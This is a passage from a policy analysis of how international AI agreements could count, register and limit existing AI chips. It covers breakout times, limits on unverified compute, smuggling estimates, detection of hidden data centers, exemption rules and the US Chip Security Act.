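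| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

If the two sides are otherwise evenly matched, the first to defect has at least a 50 per cent chance of winning. Wherever the table gives a figure below 0.5, a side is therefore better off defecting even if the other notices at once, and no improvement in verification can make the agreement stable. With a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, this happens once U(W) exceeds about 2.2. Aarne and Petrie say that U(W) would be between 2 and 10 if states valued territory and other resources in proportion to how much they had. They consider 1.5 a reasonable compromise between this and near-indifference to further gains, but this is a judgement, and the case for stability depends on it.

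Their report also contains an error about when cooperation is stable regardless of P(W|D). It gives the condition as P(doom) > 1/U(W). To find the correct one, set P(W|D) to 1, its highest possible value. The inequality becomes U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, which rearranges to:

P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W)

The published and correct conditions agree only when U(W) is 2. When U(W) is 1.5, the published condition requires a 67 per cent risk of catastrophe although 33 per cent is enough, so cooperation looks harder than it is. When U(W) is 3, the error is more dangerous, because cooperation looks safe above a 33 per cent risk when the correct threshold is 67 per cent. For example, with U(W) = 3, P(doom) = 0.4 and P(W|D) = 0.9, defecting is worth 1.62 and cooperating is worth 1. The 0.74 example comes from the correct inequality, so the error doesn't affect it.

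The model's assumption that defeat is no better than catastrophe is also somewhat optimistic. A state would probably rather lose a race than be destroyed, which makes racing less frightening. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of zero, the limit in the main example falls from 0.74 to 0.61. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this weakness but expect their basic conclusions to still hold.

### How unverified compute raises the odds of winning

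Verification mainly affects P(W|D). If a state would be caught as soon as it defected, its rival could respond at once and its odds of winning would stay close to even. Unverified compute lets the state start racing before anyone notices.

If a defector hides chips for D months, and they amount to a fraction s of what its rival could use once it joined the race, the defector's head start is roughly s × D months, the time the rival would need to do the same work. Hiding 200,000 H100-equivalents for a year would give a head start of about six weeks over a rival with as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, or about twelve weeks if the rival kept half its chips busy serving customers. Hiding a million for a year would give a head start of about seven months, or more than a year if the rival used only half its chips.

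Nobody knows how to convert a lead in months into a probability of winning. A six-week lead might not matter much in a race that lasts several years, but it could be decisive if the leader's AI systems were speeding up its research. The calculation also ignores any discoveries the defector makes along the way. Still, it suggests that the size of the hidden stock and the time it stays hidden matter about equally, so a party that can't find every chip could partly compensate by finding violations sooner.

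### Breakout

A state can also defect openly. In nuclear arms control, breakout means leaving an agreement, or ceasing to obey it, and rushing to build what it prohibited. The equivalent here would be a large forbidden training run on chips that the state already owns. At 40 per cent utilization, it would take this long:

| Unrestricted H100s | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
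| 10,000 | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

The last row uses an optimistic estimate of how well a million chips could work on one job, but even at half the speed, other states would have little time to react. Breakout is fast because the chips are already installed and connected to power, with trained staff to run them, so the owner only has to switch the chips to a different job.

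Registering a legacy chip does not slow breakout, because a registered chip is just as useful for it as a hidden one. The same is true of an equipped chip that only verifies, since its owner can stop providing certificates and use it freely. Aarne and Petrie call the capacity that remains available under a verification agreement a "compute overhang" and warn that the agreement's collapse could lead to an extremely rapid and dangerous race. In their model, the overhang has opposing effects. The other side can break out just as quickly, which keeps P(W|D) near 0.5, and a more dangerous race raises P(doom), which gives both sides more reason to cooperate. But if the agreement fails anyway, the consequences are worse.

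Under an agreement that relies on enforcement, legacy chips would be the only capacity a state could use immediately to break out, because it would otherwise have to defeat the protections on its enforcing chips or manufacture new chips. An imbalance in legacy chips between the parties therefore matters. Suppose one side has a million unrestricted H100s and the other has 100,000. The first could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in a month, while the second would need more than nine months. If this advantage raised the first side's chance of winning to 80 per cent, then at U(W) = 1.5 it would cooperate only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above 17 per cent.

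Roughly equal legacy stocks would avoid that advantage and give each side some protection against a rival that had secretly learned to bypass its enforcing chips. Large stocks on both sides would still permit a fast race, so both would do better to reduce them together. A cap on the speed of any one cluster could also slow a race. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals with such caps, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second. Even at full utilization, a cluster would need more than three years to perform 10^27 FLOP at the lower cap and about four months at the higher one.

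### Setting a limit

For a fixed dangerous capability, the parties can work out a limit from the size of run that they want to prevent, the time that it could go unnoticed and the gains in efficiency before they next revise the agreement:

maximum unverified H100s = F / (4 × 10^14 × T × g^r)

Here F is the size of the run in FLOP at today's efficiency, T is the time before discovery in seconds, g is the yearly efficiency gain and r is the number of years until the next revision. If the parties want to prevent a run of 10^26 FLOP, expect to discover a secret cluster within a year, assume efficiency triples each year and revise the agreement every two years, the limit is about 880 H100s. For a run of 10^27 FLOP, the limit is about 8,800.

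Both figures are below the 10,000 H100-equivalents at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become difficult, the lower one far below and the higher one slightly. They also think a determined state might hide between 10,000 and 100,000. An agreement to prevent a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today therefore can't rely on finding hidden clusters. It would also need controls on chip supply, security for existing models and perhaps limits on research. Known legacy chips count towards the limit too, unless other parties can check how those chips are used.

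If the concern is a race between rivals, an agreement can tolerate more unverified compute. If each side could accept its rival hiding 5 per cent of the research compute that OpenAI had in late 2025, the limit would be about 44,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.2 per cent of the world stock. A year of secret work at that scale would be worth less than three weeks of the other side's research. The limit could rise as frontier developers' research compute grew. Hiding that many chips would be difficult, though Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule it out.

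Guarding against breakout requires a separate limit on all of a party's unrestricted chips, including those in the register. To guarantee 90 days' warning before anyone could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP, each side would have to keep fewer than 320,000 unrestricted H100s. OpenAI alone had access to more than five times that many at the end of 2025. No plausible improvement in detection would close that gap, so a state that wants this much warning will need most existing chips to be upgraded, confined or retired.

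## Counting and registering the chips that already exist

None of these limits can take effect until the parties know which chips exist, who holds them and where. A one-off census would establish this for existing chips, and a register would then record each time a chip is sold, moved or scrapped. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares such a register to nuclear material accountancy, the bookkeeping inspectors use to track uranium and plutonium, and rates the register as feasible in the near term.

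### Taking the census

The parties first have to agree on which chips to count, and US export controls offer a starting definition. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie judge that the October 2023 version covered the relevant chips, because buyers who had been legally working around the rules switched to smuggling. They would set a low registration threshold for data center chips. A register costs little to run, and a government can extend its oversight to a registered chip much more easily than to one it has lost track of. Gains in training efficiency also favor a low threshold, because a cluster that looks harmless during the census may become a concern before its chips wear out. Scher and colleagues would register any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents.

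The chip makers then hand over their sales records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that inspectors compare these with factory output logs, customs and shipping papers, and the purchase records of cloud companies. Meanwhile, owners declare what they have. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives each government 120 days to list the location, type and quantity of the chips in its clusters, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. Matching the two sets of records gives a balance:

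unaccounted chips = made − unsold − declared − verifiably destroyed

Nvidia has already done something like this for one customer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's count at the company's sites found about 86,000. The difference of roughly 50,000 doesn't prove that anyone smuggled the chips, but it gives investigators a place to start. A balance based on serial numbers is far more precise than public estimates of the world stock, which are too rough to reveal 44,000 missing chips among 20 million.

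The register then needs to list each chip's owner and site, and preferably its main user. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which Epoch AI puts at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A register that listed only owners would list all of that capacity under xAI. Ownership itself can be unclear. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that technology companies sometimes share their data centers with developers or outside investors.

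From then on, the register has to be updated as chips change hands. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would require producers, sellers and resellers to report every transfer, and would later add random audits. Scher and colleagues want 14 days' notice before a chip moves, even within one country. They would also count a broken or surplus chip as a working one until the treaty's supervisory body has certified its destruction. Otherwise an owner could report a good chip as scrap and keep it.

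Chips that owners threw away before the census are harder to account for. If owners had scrapped 2 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 without keeping proof, 400,000 would be missing for innocent reasons, and a state could claim that chips it had hidden had been scrapped too. Governments could shrink this gap by asking large owners, well before any treaty exists, to keep their dead chips or at least records of them.

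If the world stock of chips grows 2.6-fold a year, it would increase by about 37 per cent during the 120 days that the draft treaty allows, so makers would have to start registering new chips at the point of sale before the census of old ones began. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip is registered this way, the parties only need to search for hidden capacity that existed when the agreement started.

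### Who holds the stock

Aarne and Petrie expect a census to reach very high coverage fairly easily. They argue that a few multinational companies hold the vast majority of AI chips, house them in a limited number of large data centers, and already have to keep records for export control.

The data on production and ownership mostly support this. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they use. Each chip model uses a fixed amount of memory, so the memory firms' sales should match the number of chips made and can be used to check the chip makers' figures. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch's data, Koopmanschap and Barten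 count 15.7 million that Epoch traces to a named company. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies as a group, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known owners and unknown ones.

There is less public evidence about sites. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centers covers facilities with only 15 per cent of the world's AI compute. More could be located than that, since Epoch looked for big sites it could confirm from public sources, and owners know where their own chips are. But Epoch warns, in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that many data centers below 100 megawatts (MW) could add up to a significant amount of compute. 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW by the power figures in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, so a site just under 100 MW could hold more than 75,000 of them.

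A census that finds nearly all chips may still miss too many. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that locating a very large percentage of chips at the start would leave little room for an evader. But with a stock of 20 million, a census would have to cover 99.8 per cent to leave no more than 44,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for, the example limit for a race between rivals. The limit of 880, meant to prevent a specific dangerous capability, would require 99.996 per cent. Full cooperation from the five biggest owners would bring coverage to 71 per cent, and the remaining chips would take much more work per chip to count.

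The well-documented chips are also mostly on one side of the most likely agreement. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports estimates, based on customs and production data, that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Because China's share is small, a census could cover nearly all of the world's chips and still miss a large part of China's.

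### Gaps in the records

Aarne and Petrie accept that governments could press companies to falsify their records, and that proving the absence of secret state data centers would be very difficult. Smugglers have already found ways to deceive inspectors. In written testimony to a US House committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen cites reporting that smugglers expecting an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes allegations that a co-founder of server maker Supermicro and two colleagues faked documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits. Inspectors should therefore not rely on labels. Where a chip supports attestation, its cryptographic key is much harder to copy than a sticker.

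Chips in storage are easy to overlook because they use no electricity. At the end of 2025, 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents had been sold but were not yet running. Epoch AI excludes makers' unsold inventory and counts a chip as sold when the maker delivers it to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. A census would therefore need declarations from assemblers, distributors and warehouse operators as well as data center owners.

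Nvidia's and TSMC's records don't cover chips that a country designs and makes for itself, of which Huawei's are the main example. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, perhaps falling to around 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't obtain foreign memory. Even so, 4 per cent would be 400,000 H100-equivalents for every 10 million that Nvidia makes. To verify Huawei's output, other states would need access to Chinese factories or their records, which is why Aarne and Petrie want to register chip factories and some of their manufacturing equipment along with the chips.

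### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is the best-studied gap. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a shell company in a country such as Malaysia typically imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. The makers' records still list these chips under an owner that no longer has them or no longer exists, so a census could show that they are missing but not where they are.

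Epoch AI used two methods to estimate that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One estimate, by Epoch, starts from diverted chips, meaning those that left legitimate supply chains. Epoch listed 12 alleged cases from indictments and press investigations, totalling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted them for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, then scaled the result up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. The estimate depends heavily on two cases, Megaspeed and Supermicro, which account for almost 90 per cent of the listed total. The Supermicro indictment alleges $2.5 billion in diverted servers but explicitly claims that only $510 million worth reached China. The scaling is also uncertain. Epoch assumes that about a quarter of diverted compute is detected,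 with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, and bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The other estimate starts from resale inside China. Epoch multiplied the likely number of sellers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the likely volume of each, from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After allowing for buyers who deal directly with smugglers, it got a median of 700,000 chips. Epoch then averaged random draws from the two estimates' distributions, which produced a narrower interval than either estimate had alone. The narrower interval is reasonable if the errors are independent, but both estimates use some of the same cases, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published range.

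Epoch took the seller method from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's study for the Washington think tank CNAS (2025). They had also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, with an implied stock of about 100,000 H100s, although they called the data patchy and likely unreliable. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later extended their 2024 estimate to 2025. In H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI converts them, the three estimates compare as follows:

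| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval | Share of world stock at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 | 1.5% (0.2–9%) |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 2.3% (1–6.5%) |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | 3.3% (1.5–8%) |

Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the later two build on the first. Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If prices and the mix of chips were the same as in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would represent roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents passing through Malaysia alone. The gap also suggests that Chinese customs officials recorded many servers that Malaysia did not, so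 a census with access to both countries' records could count some of these chips.

Investigators can trace very few diverted chips from public documents alone. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted chips diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.3 per cent of the value alleged in the Megaspeed and Supermicro cases. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents and says its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

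Even the bottom of Epoch's range is more than six times the 44,000 H100-equivalents in the race example. But these chips are spread among many buyers, so the total is not the size of one hidden project. Sellers have described orders of 200 or 300 at a time, and occasionally thousands. For an agreement with China, these chips' share of Chinese compute may matter more than their number. Epoch's median estimate of that share is roughly a third, and its upper bound is more than half. Owners in China would have more reason to declare these chips if the United States agreed not to confiscate them or pursue their suppliers.

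### Searching for undeclared sites

Hidden chips that are running need power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW, mainly because their cooling equipment distinguishes them from other buildings. Smaller facilities are harder to find because they look more ordinary and there are more buildings to check. At 1.3 kilowatts per H100, a hidden stock of 44,000 would draw about 57 MW, which should be visible if the chips are all in one place, but splitting them evenly across six sites would keep each site below 10 MW. A stock of 880 would draw only a little over 1 MW, far below that threshold.

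Electricity records can help narrow the search, although they may miss a site that generates its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 MW of capacity. There are surely more now, but an international inspectorate could still work through a list of roughly that size.

Data centers need many specialised components besides chips, so Baker and colleagues also suggest checking the records of the companies that supply them. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that Chinese operators applying for permits named the restricted chips they intended to use. These applications don't prove that the operators had the chips, and a state that wanted to hide a project would not file them. Construction may still reveal a hidden project.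 *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater site would be much harder to detect once finished than while someone was building and supplying it. For sites built before an agreement, analysts could detect the construction only in archived satellite images.

People who work on a secret project can also expose it, and MIRI's proposed treaty would reward and protect researchers who do. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to watch for AI researchers whose behaviour suddenly changes, investigate possible front companies and try to infiltrate rival agencies. They note that such agencies have already identified undeclared nuclear facilities for international inspectors to investigate. These methods depend less on a building's size than satellite surveillance does, but a small site employs fewer people who might talk.

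The published analyses give little basis for estimating the probability of detection. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the site size at which detection becomes difficult, not the probability of finding a given site in a year, and Epoch's detection rate for smuggling is partly a guess. The Supermicro case gives one rough indication of delay. The $510 million of servers allegedly reached China in April and May 2025, and the arrests came about ten months later, in March 2026. US officials had put a hold on some shipments before the charges became public, so they must have had suspicions earlier.

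The delay matters because the limits of 880 and 44,000 both assume about a year of secret work. If inspectors had a 50 per cent chance of finding a given site each year, half of all hidden sites would stay hidden for one year and a quarter for two. If the chance were 25 per cent, 56 per cent would stay hidden for two years. Three independent detection methods, each with a 30 per cent chance of finding a site within a year, would together have a 66 per cent chance. In practice the gain would be smaller, because an owner who takes care to hide a site from satellites will probably take care with invoices and staff too. If the parties plan for two years of secrecy instead of one, the limit of 880 H100s falls to 440.

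### The check on South Africa's inventory

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) draws lessons for rules on large-scale AI development from more than 50 years of international nuclear verification. The nuclear case closest to a chip census is South Africa, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an inventory of its nuclear material that October. South Africa had been enriching uranium without full international inspection since the 1970s, so the IAEA had to check both that the listed material was there and that the list was complete. Completeness became much more important in March 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty.

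Inspectors tested it by reconstructing what the country's pilot enrichment plant had produced. Enrichment separates uranium into a product with more of the isotope uranium-235 and a waste stream with less, so the quantities have to balance:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste

The inspectors could estimate how much highly enriched uranium the plant should have made by comparing its operating records with the remaining material and waste. The first calculations showed an apparent discrepancy. After more work on the records and measurements, the IAEA reported in 1993 that the figures were reasonably consistent and that it had found no sign of an incomplete inventory. It could not rule out small omissions, because such measurements always have a margin of error.

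Chips are easier to count than uranium because they come in whole units with serial numbers. Inspectors could also reconstruct a factory's past output from the silicon wafers it processed, the fraction of chips that worked and the memory its customers bought, much as the waste from enrichment provides physical evidence of what a plant made. But this would check only the total number of chips, since a chip removed from a data center leaves nothing behind to show where its owner has taken it.

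South Africa's programme was also small, and the IAEA still took about two years to check it, even with the government's help. The government had already given up its weapons and wanted other countries to believe it, so it opened its records, let inspectors visit sites not on its list and made former staff available. A state that held back some chips in case an AI agreement collapsed would have strong reason to refuse inspectors that kind of access.

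## Rules for exempting existing chips

Besides registering old chips, the parties have to decide what owners may do with them. Requiring a flexHEG in every chip from the first day would shut down nearly all of the world's AI compute. Any realistic plan therefore exempts some existing chips, at least for a while. How much the plan achieves depends on which chips qualify, from what date and on what terms.

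### Which chips and which date

US export controls define an advanced AI chip mainly by a score called total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. Since October 2023 the main threshold has been 4,800, and a second test covers smaller chips with high performance for their size. Chipmakers respond to any threshold by designing chips just below it. Nvidia's H20 scores only about 2,400, but it reads from memory faster than an H100, which makes it good at running trained models. An agreement that covers running AI systems as well as training them would also need a threshold for memory speed.

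Aarne and Petrie expect states to keep renegotiating these thresholds, because no technical mechanism stops a state with its own chip factories from making unequipped chips above an agreed threshold.

The cut-off date can be based on a chip's manufacture, sale, export or installation. Manufacture is the easiest to prove because factories log every batch, but a manufacture date exempts chips still in warehouses. A sale date brings the maker's unsold inventory under the rules, although the maker could sell that inventory to a friendly distributor the day before the cut-off. An export date does not cover a country's domestic stock. An installation date covers the most chips, including the millions that have been sold but not yet switched on, but inspectors would have to establish which chips were running on the cut-off date.

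The parties also have to decide whether a chip stays exempt after it is resold. If it does, old chips will tend to end up with whoever most wants unverified compute. If resale ends the exemption, owners can still keep their chips and rent them out.

### Five forms of exemption

| Rule | Cost to owners | What it leaves unverified | Main ways to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | None | The location and use of every old chip | Passing off new chips as old ones |
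| Exemption on registration | Paperwork and disclosure of sites | What the chips do | Not declaring chips, or reporting working ones as scrap |
| Cap on cluster size | Little for small jobs, but large training runs become impossible | What each cluster does, and whether clusters work together | Linking clusters over outside networks |
| Stated uses only | Loss of all other uses, plus record-keeping | Whether the work matches the statement | Disguising the work or the customer |
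| Exemption that expires | The remaining value of chips that still work | Everything, until the expiry date | Winning an extension, or moving chips to a state outside the agreement |

Full exemption makes sense only for chips too weak or too scattered to matter. Other chips have to be registered before the stricter rules can be enforced on them.

A cap on cluster size limits the largest training run an owner can do without reducing the owner's total compute. Suppose a company has 16,000 exempt H100s and the cap is 1,000 per cluster. At 40 per cent utilization, the whole fleet could perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and a single cluster about 3 × 10^24. The company could serve customers much as before, because one server or rack can usually hold a copy of a model. But if it secretly linked its 16 clusters and lost 30 per cent of its output to slow connections, it could complete a run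 of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in the same period. To enforce the cap, inspectors would therefore need to be able to check the network connections as well as count the chips.

A fixed cap also becomes less strict as training methods improve. If training efficiency triples each year, a cap of 1,000 would have to fall to about 110 within two years to stay equally strict. Aarne and Petrie suggest tightening the cap if oversight works badly or small clusters prove more dangerous than expected, and relaxing it if oversight works well.

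A rule that permits only stated uses might let exempt chips serve customers but not train models. The ban on training has become harder to police because much of modern training consists of a model generating answers and then learning from the graded results, and the generating step closely resembles ordinary service. Restricting whom the chips serve is easier, and the US Commerce Department already does this. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, an overseas data center operator can need a licence if it starts using advanced chips already on site to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Governments can therefore regulate chips long after their sale, although a customer could still evade this rule by renting through a company registered elsewhere.

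An expiry date is the only one of these rules that eventually removes the old chips' advantage. It costs little if it falls near the end of a chip's working life, but by then better training methods may have made the chips much more dangerous. Owners must also believe that the government will enforce the date. If they expect an extension, they will keep their chips and lobby for one.

These rules work best together. A sensible combination would register every chip above a low threshold, cap unequipped clusters from the start, and set an expiry date that the parties can bring forward but can postpone only by unanimous consent.

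### Consumer graphics chips

The graphics chips in gaming computers are the strongest candidates for full exemption. Some exceed thresholds meant for data center chips. Nvidia's RTX 4090, for example, scores about 5,300 on the US measure, a third of the H100's score. Aarne and Petrie note that gaming chips are arguably more cost-effective for AI than data center chips, but that major companies don't use them at scale, for a mix of legal and practical reasons. Gaming chips have less memory and much slower links to other chips.

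Aarne and Petrie think governments could probably exempt consumer chips if they took reasonable steps to stop any one buyer from accumulating them. Data center inspections would probably reveal a large company or state that tried, and the accumulation would be more obvious the more of the supply it took. If necessary, distributors could show that a random sample of their chips had gone to ordinary customers. Governments could also put a small tax on fast networking in consumer products, so that most buyers would choose chips that are hard to combine.

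This argument is persuasive for an agreement about a race between states. To reach the example limit of 44,000 unverified H100-equivalents, a secret project would need more than 130,000 RTX 4090s. The argument is much weaker for an agreement meant to prevent a particular dangerous capability. The example limit there was 880 H100-equivalents, or about 2,600 RTX 4090s, which a determined buyer could collect from many shops without attracting attention. Slow links between the cards would make them less effective for a single training run, but would matter less for running or fine-tuning a stolen model, which can take far fewer chips.

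Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of consumer compute could turn out to be a serious threat. Even then, they doubt that restricting new consumer chips would help much, because recalling those already in people's homes would be impractical. They would instead rely on protecting powerful models from theft, and on intelligence agencies and police. Part of the reason for the exemption is therefore that governments have little control over these chips.

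### Buying early and keeping old chips

Economists have studied similar rules for cars and power stations. They call rules that are stricter for newer equipment "vintage-differentiated regulation". In *Differentiated Regulation* (1982), Howard Gruenspecht examined US emission standards for new cars. Stricter standards raised the price of new cars, which made used cars more valuable, so owners took longer to scrap them. Because older cars polluted more, his simulations suggested that tighter standards could increase total emissions for the first few years.

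Robert Stavins reviewed the wider evidence on such rules in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006). He concluded that they slow the replacement of old equipment, make regulation more expensive for what it achieves, and in some conditions leave pollution higher than it would be with no rule. They remain popular partly because changing the rules for existing equipment seems unfair, and partly because established firms benefit when newcomers have to meet a higher standard. A company with many exempt chips would have the same reason to favor a generous exemption.

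The size of the effect varies. Mark Jacobsen and Arthur van Benthem estimated in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy* (2015) that longer use of old cars cancels 13 to 16 per cent of the fuel savings expected from US efficiency standards. Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue found in *Differential Environmental Regulation* (1993) that stricter rules for new power plants had raised the average age of utilities' equipment, but did not find that the rules had significantly increased emissions. These results suggest that an exemption would weaken a flexHEG requirement without defeating it.

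Buyers also respond before a rule takes effect. *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (Katherine Rittenhouse and Matthew Zaragoza-Watkins, 2018) found that US sales of heavy trucks jumped in the months before stricter emission standards began in 2007 and then slumped. *China's internet giants order $5bn of Nvidia chips to power AI ambitions* (Financial Times, August 2023) reported that Chinese companies were rushing to buy chips because they feared new US controls. The US issued those controls two months later.

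Stockpiling chips only to avoid the cost of a flexHEG would save money for just a short period before the cut-off date, because chips become 30 per cent more cost-effective each year and a buyer who stores them misses that gain. If a flexHEG adds 10 per cent to the price, buying early saves money only within about four months of the cut-off. This limit doesn't apply to buyers who want to keep chips that nobody can monitor or restrict.

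Short notice would reduce stockpiling, but makers need time to redesign their chips. If they took four years, the legacy stock would grow about 46-fold at the latest rate, even if nobody bought early. A government could instead announce the terms for chips made in the interim at the same time as the cut-off date. Chips made before the announcement might get a long exemption, and those made between the announcement and the cut-off a short one with a tighter cluster cap. Buyers would then know that unequipped chips bought late would lose much of their value.

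### An owner's choice

Suppose an owner needs the computing capacity of one H100 and already has one, which costs $2,000 a year in power, space and repairs. New capacity costs $12,000 per H100-equivalent and lasts four years, which works out to $3,000 a year to buy and another $500 a year to run. The purchase price falls by a factor of 1.3 each year. These are round figures for illustration.

Today the owner should keep the old chip, since $2,000 is less than $3,500. Replacing it pays once the yearly cost of the new capacity has fallen to the old chip's running cost:

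3,000 × (1 + p) / 1.3^t + 500 = 2,000 − v

Here t is the number of years until replacement, p is the extra cost of a flexHEG as a fraction of the price, and v is what the owner would pay each year to avoid the flexHEG's rules.

| Extra price of flexHEG (p) | Yearly value of freedom from its rules (v) | Replacement pays after |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.6 years |
| 10% | None | 3.0 years |
| 30% | None | 3.6 years |
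| 10% | $500 | 4.6 years |
| 10% | $1,500 | Never |

A 10 per cent price increase delays replacement by only about four months. Aarne and Petrie use overheads of 5 and 10 per cent as examples in discussing duplicate security components, but nobody has built a flexHEG at scale, and the real figure could be different. The rules that the flexHEG enforces may matter far more than its price. An owner who values being free of them at $500 a year will wait another year and a half to replace the old chip, and one who values it at $1,500 a year will keep the chip until it breaks. An exemption is therefore most attractive to owners who most want to avoid the rules, and these are the owners the agreement most needs to cover.

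A yearly fee on exempt chips could offset the incentive. In this example, $150 would offset a 10 per cent price increase, and another $500 would be needed if the owner valued freedom from the rules at $500. But a fee wouldn't deter a state that wanted the chips for a secret project, and it would do little during a shortage. When customers will rent every available chip, as they have in 2026, an owner who buys a new chip can keep the old one running too.

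### Fairness between states

If the United States holds 72 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and China holds 10 per cent, the United States has roughly 14.4 million and China roughly 2 million. A full exemption would preserve this sevenfold American lead in unrestricted chips.

Requiring every state to upgrade or retire the same percentage of its chips would preserve the ratio too. Setting the same absolute limit for each state would remove the disparity. If each side could keep 320,000 unrestricted H100s, the number that gives 90 days' warning of a 10^27 FLOP run, the United States would have to upgrade, confine or retire 98 per cent of its stock and China 84 per cent. American companies would object to the larger loss, but China would have little reason to accept an arrangement that left the United States with seven times its breakout capacity.

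If exemptions expire on a fixed date, a country under export controls will lose capacity that it can't replace, while a country that can buy equipped chips will replace its old ones over a few years. A fairer agreement would let the restricted country exchange its old chips for equipped ones, or start its expiry period only when it could buy them. Exporters would take less risk in selling chips whose use they could verify. Exempting any chip that is registered would also amount to an amnesty for chips smuggled into China, which the United States might find hard to accept.

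### The US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the closest thing to a real-world test of these choices. The bill would require a way to check whether advanced AI chips sent abroad have reached prohibited destinations such as China, but it doesn't attempt to verify what the chips compute. Its House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a detailed version in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The following details come from that text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026).

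The requirement applies to data center chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. US law defines the last of these as a change in the chip's end use or end user. The bill therefore reaches some chips already sold, but only when something happens to them. Consider three H100s that Nvidia sold in 2024:

- One is in a data center in Virginia. The bill does not direct the Commerce Department to apply any requirement to it.
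- Another has been in Malaysia since 2024 with the same owner and user. On the most natural reading it needs no new security mechanism, although Commerce could check who owns it and where it is.
- The third is also in Malaysia, and its owner sells it to another local company in 2028. The sale is a transfer within a foreign country, so the requirement applies.

This amounts to an exemption that ends when a chip is transferred. An August 2025 amendment from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) was worded more clearly, requiring the mechanism before a chip was exported or transferred. Under either version, owners abroad would have a reason to rent out the computing power of their old chips instead of selling the chips.

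The bill accepts several forms of verification. One is a periodic audit or inventory at the buyer's site. Another is a periodic declaration that all of a company's chips are accounted for, made by a company that is headquartered in the US or that Commerce considers reliable. The bill calls this an attestation, but it is a company's statement rather than a cryptographic signature from a chip. A third is a "ping", in which a server at a known location measures how long the chip takes to reply. Commerce can also accept other methods that give significant confidence. The bill does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or a tracking method that needs physical changes to the hardware, so old chips could comply without new parts.

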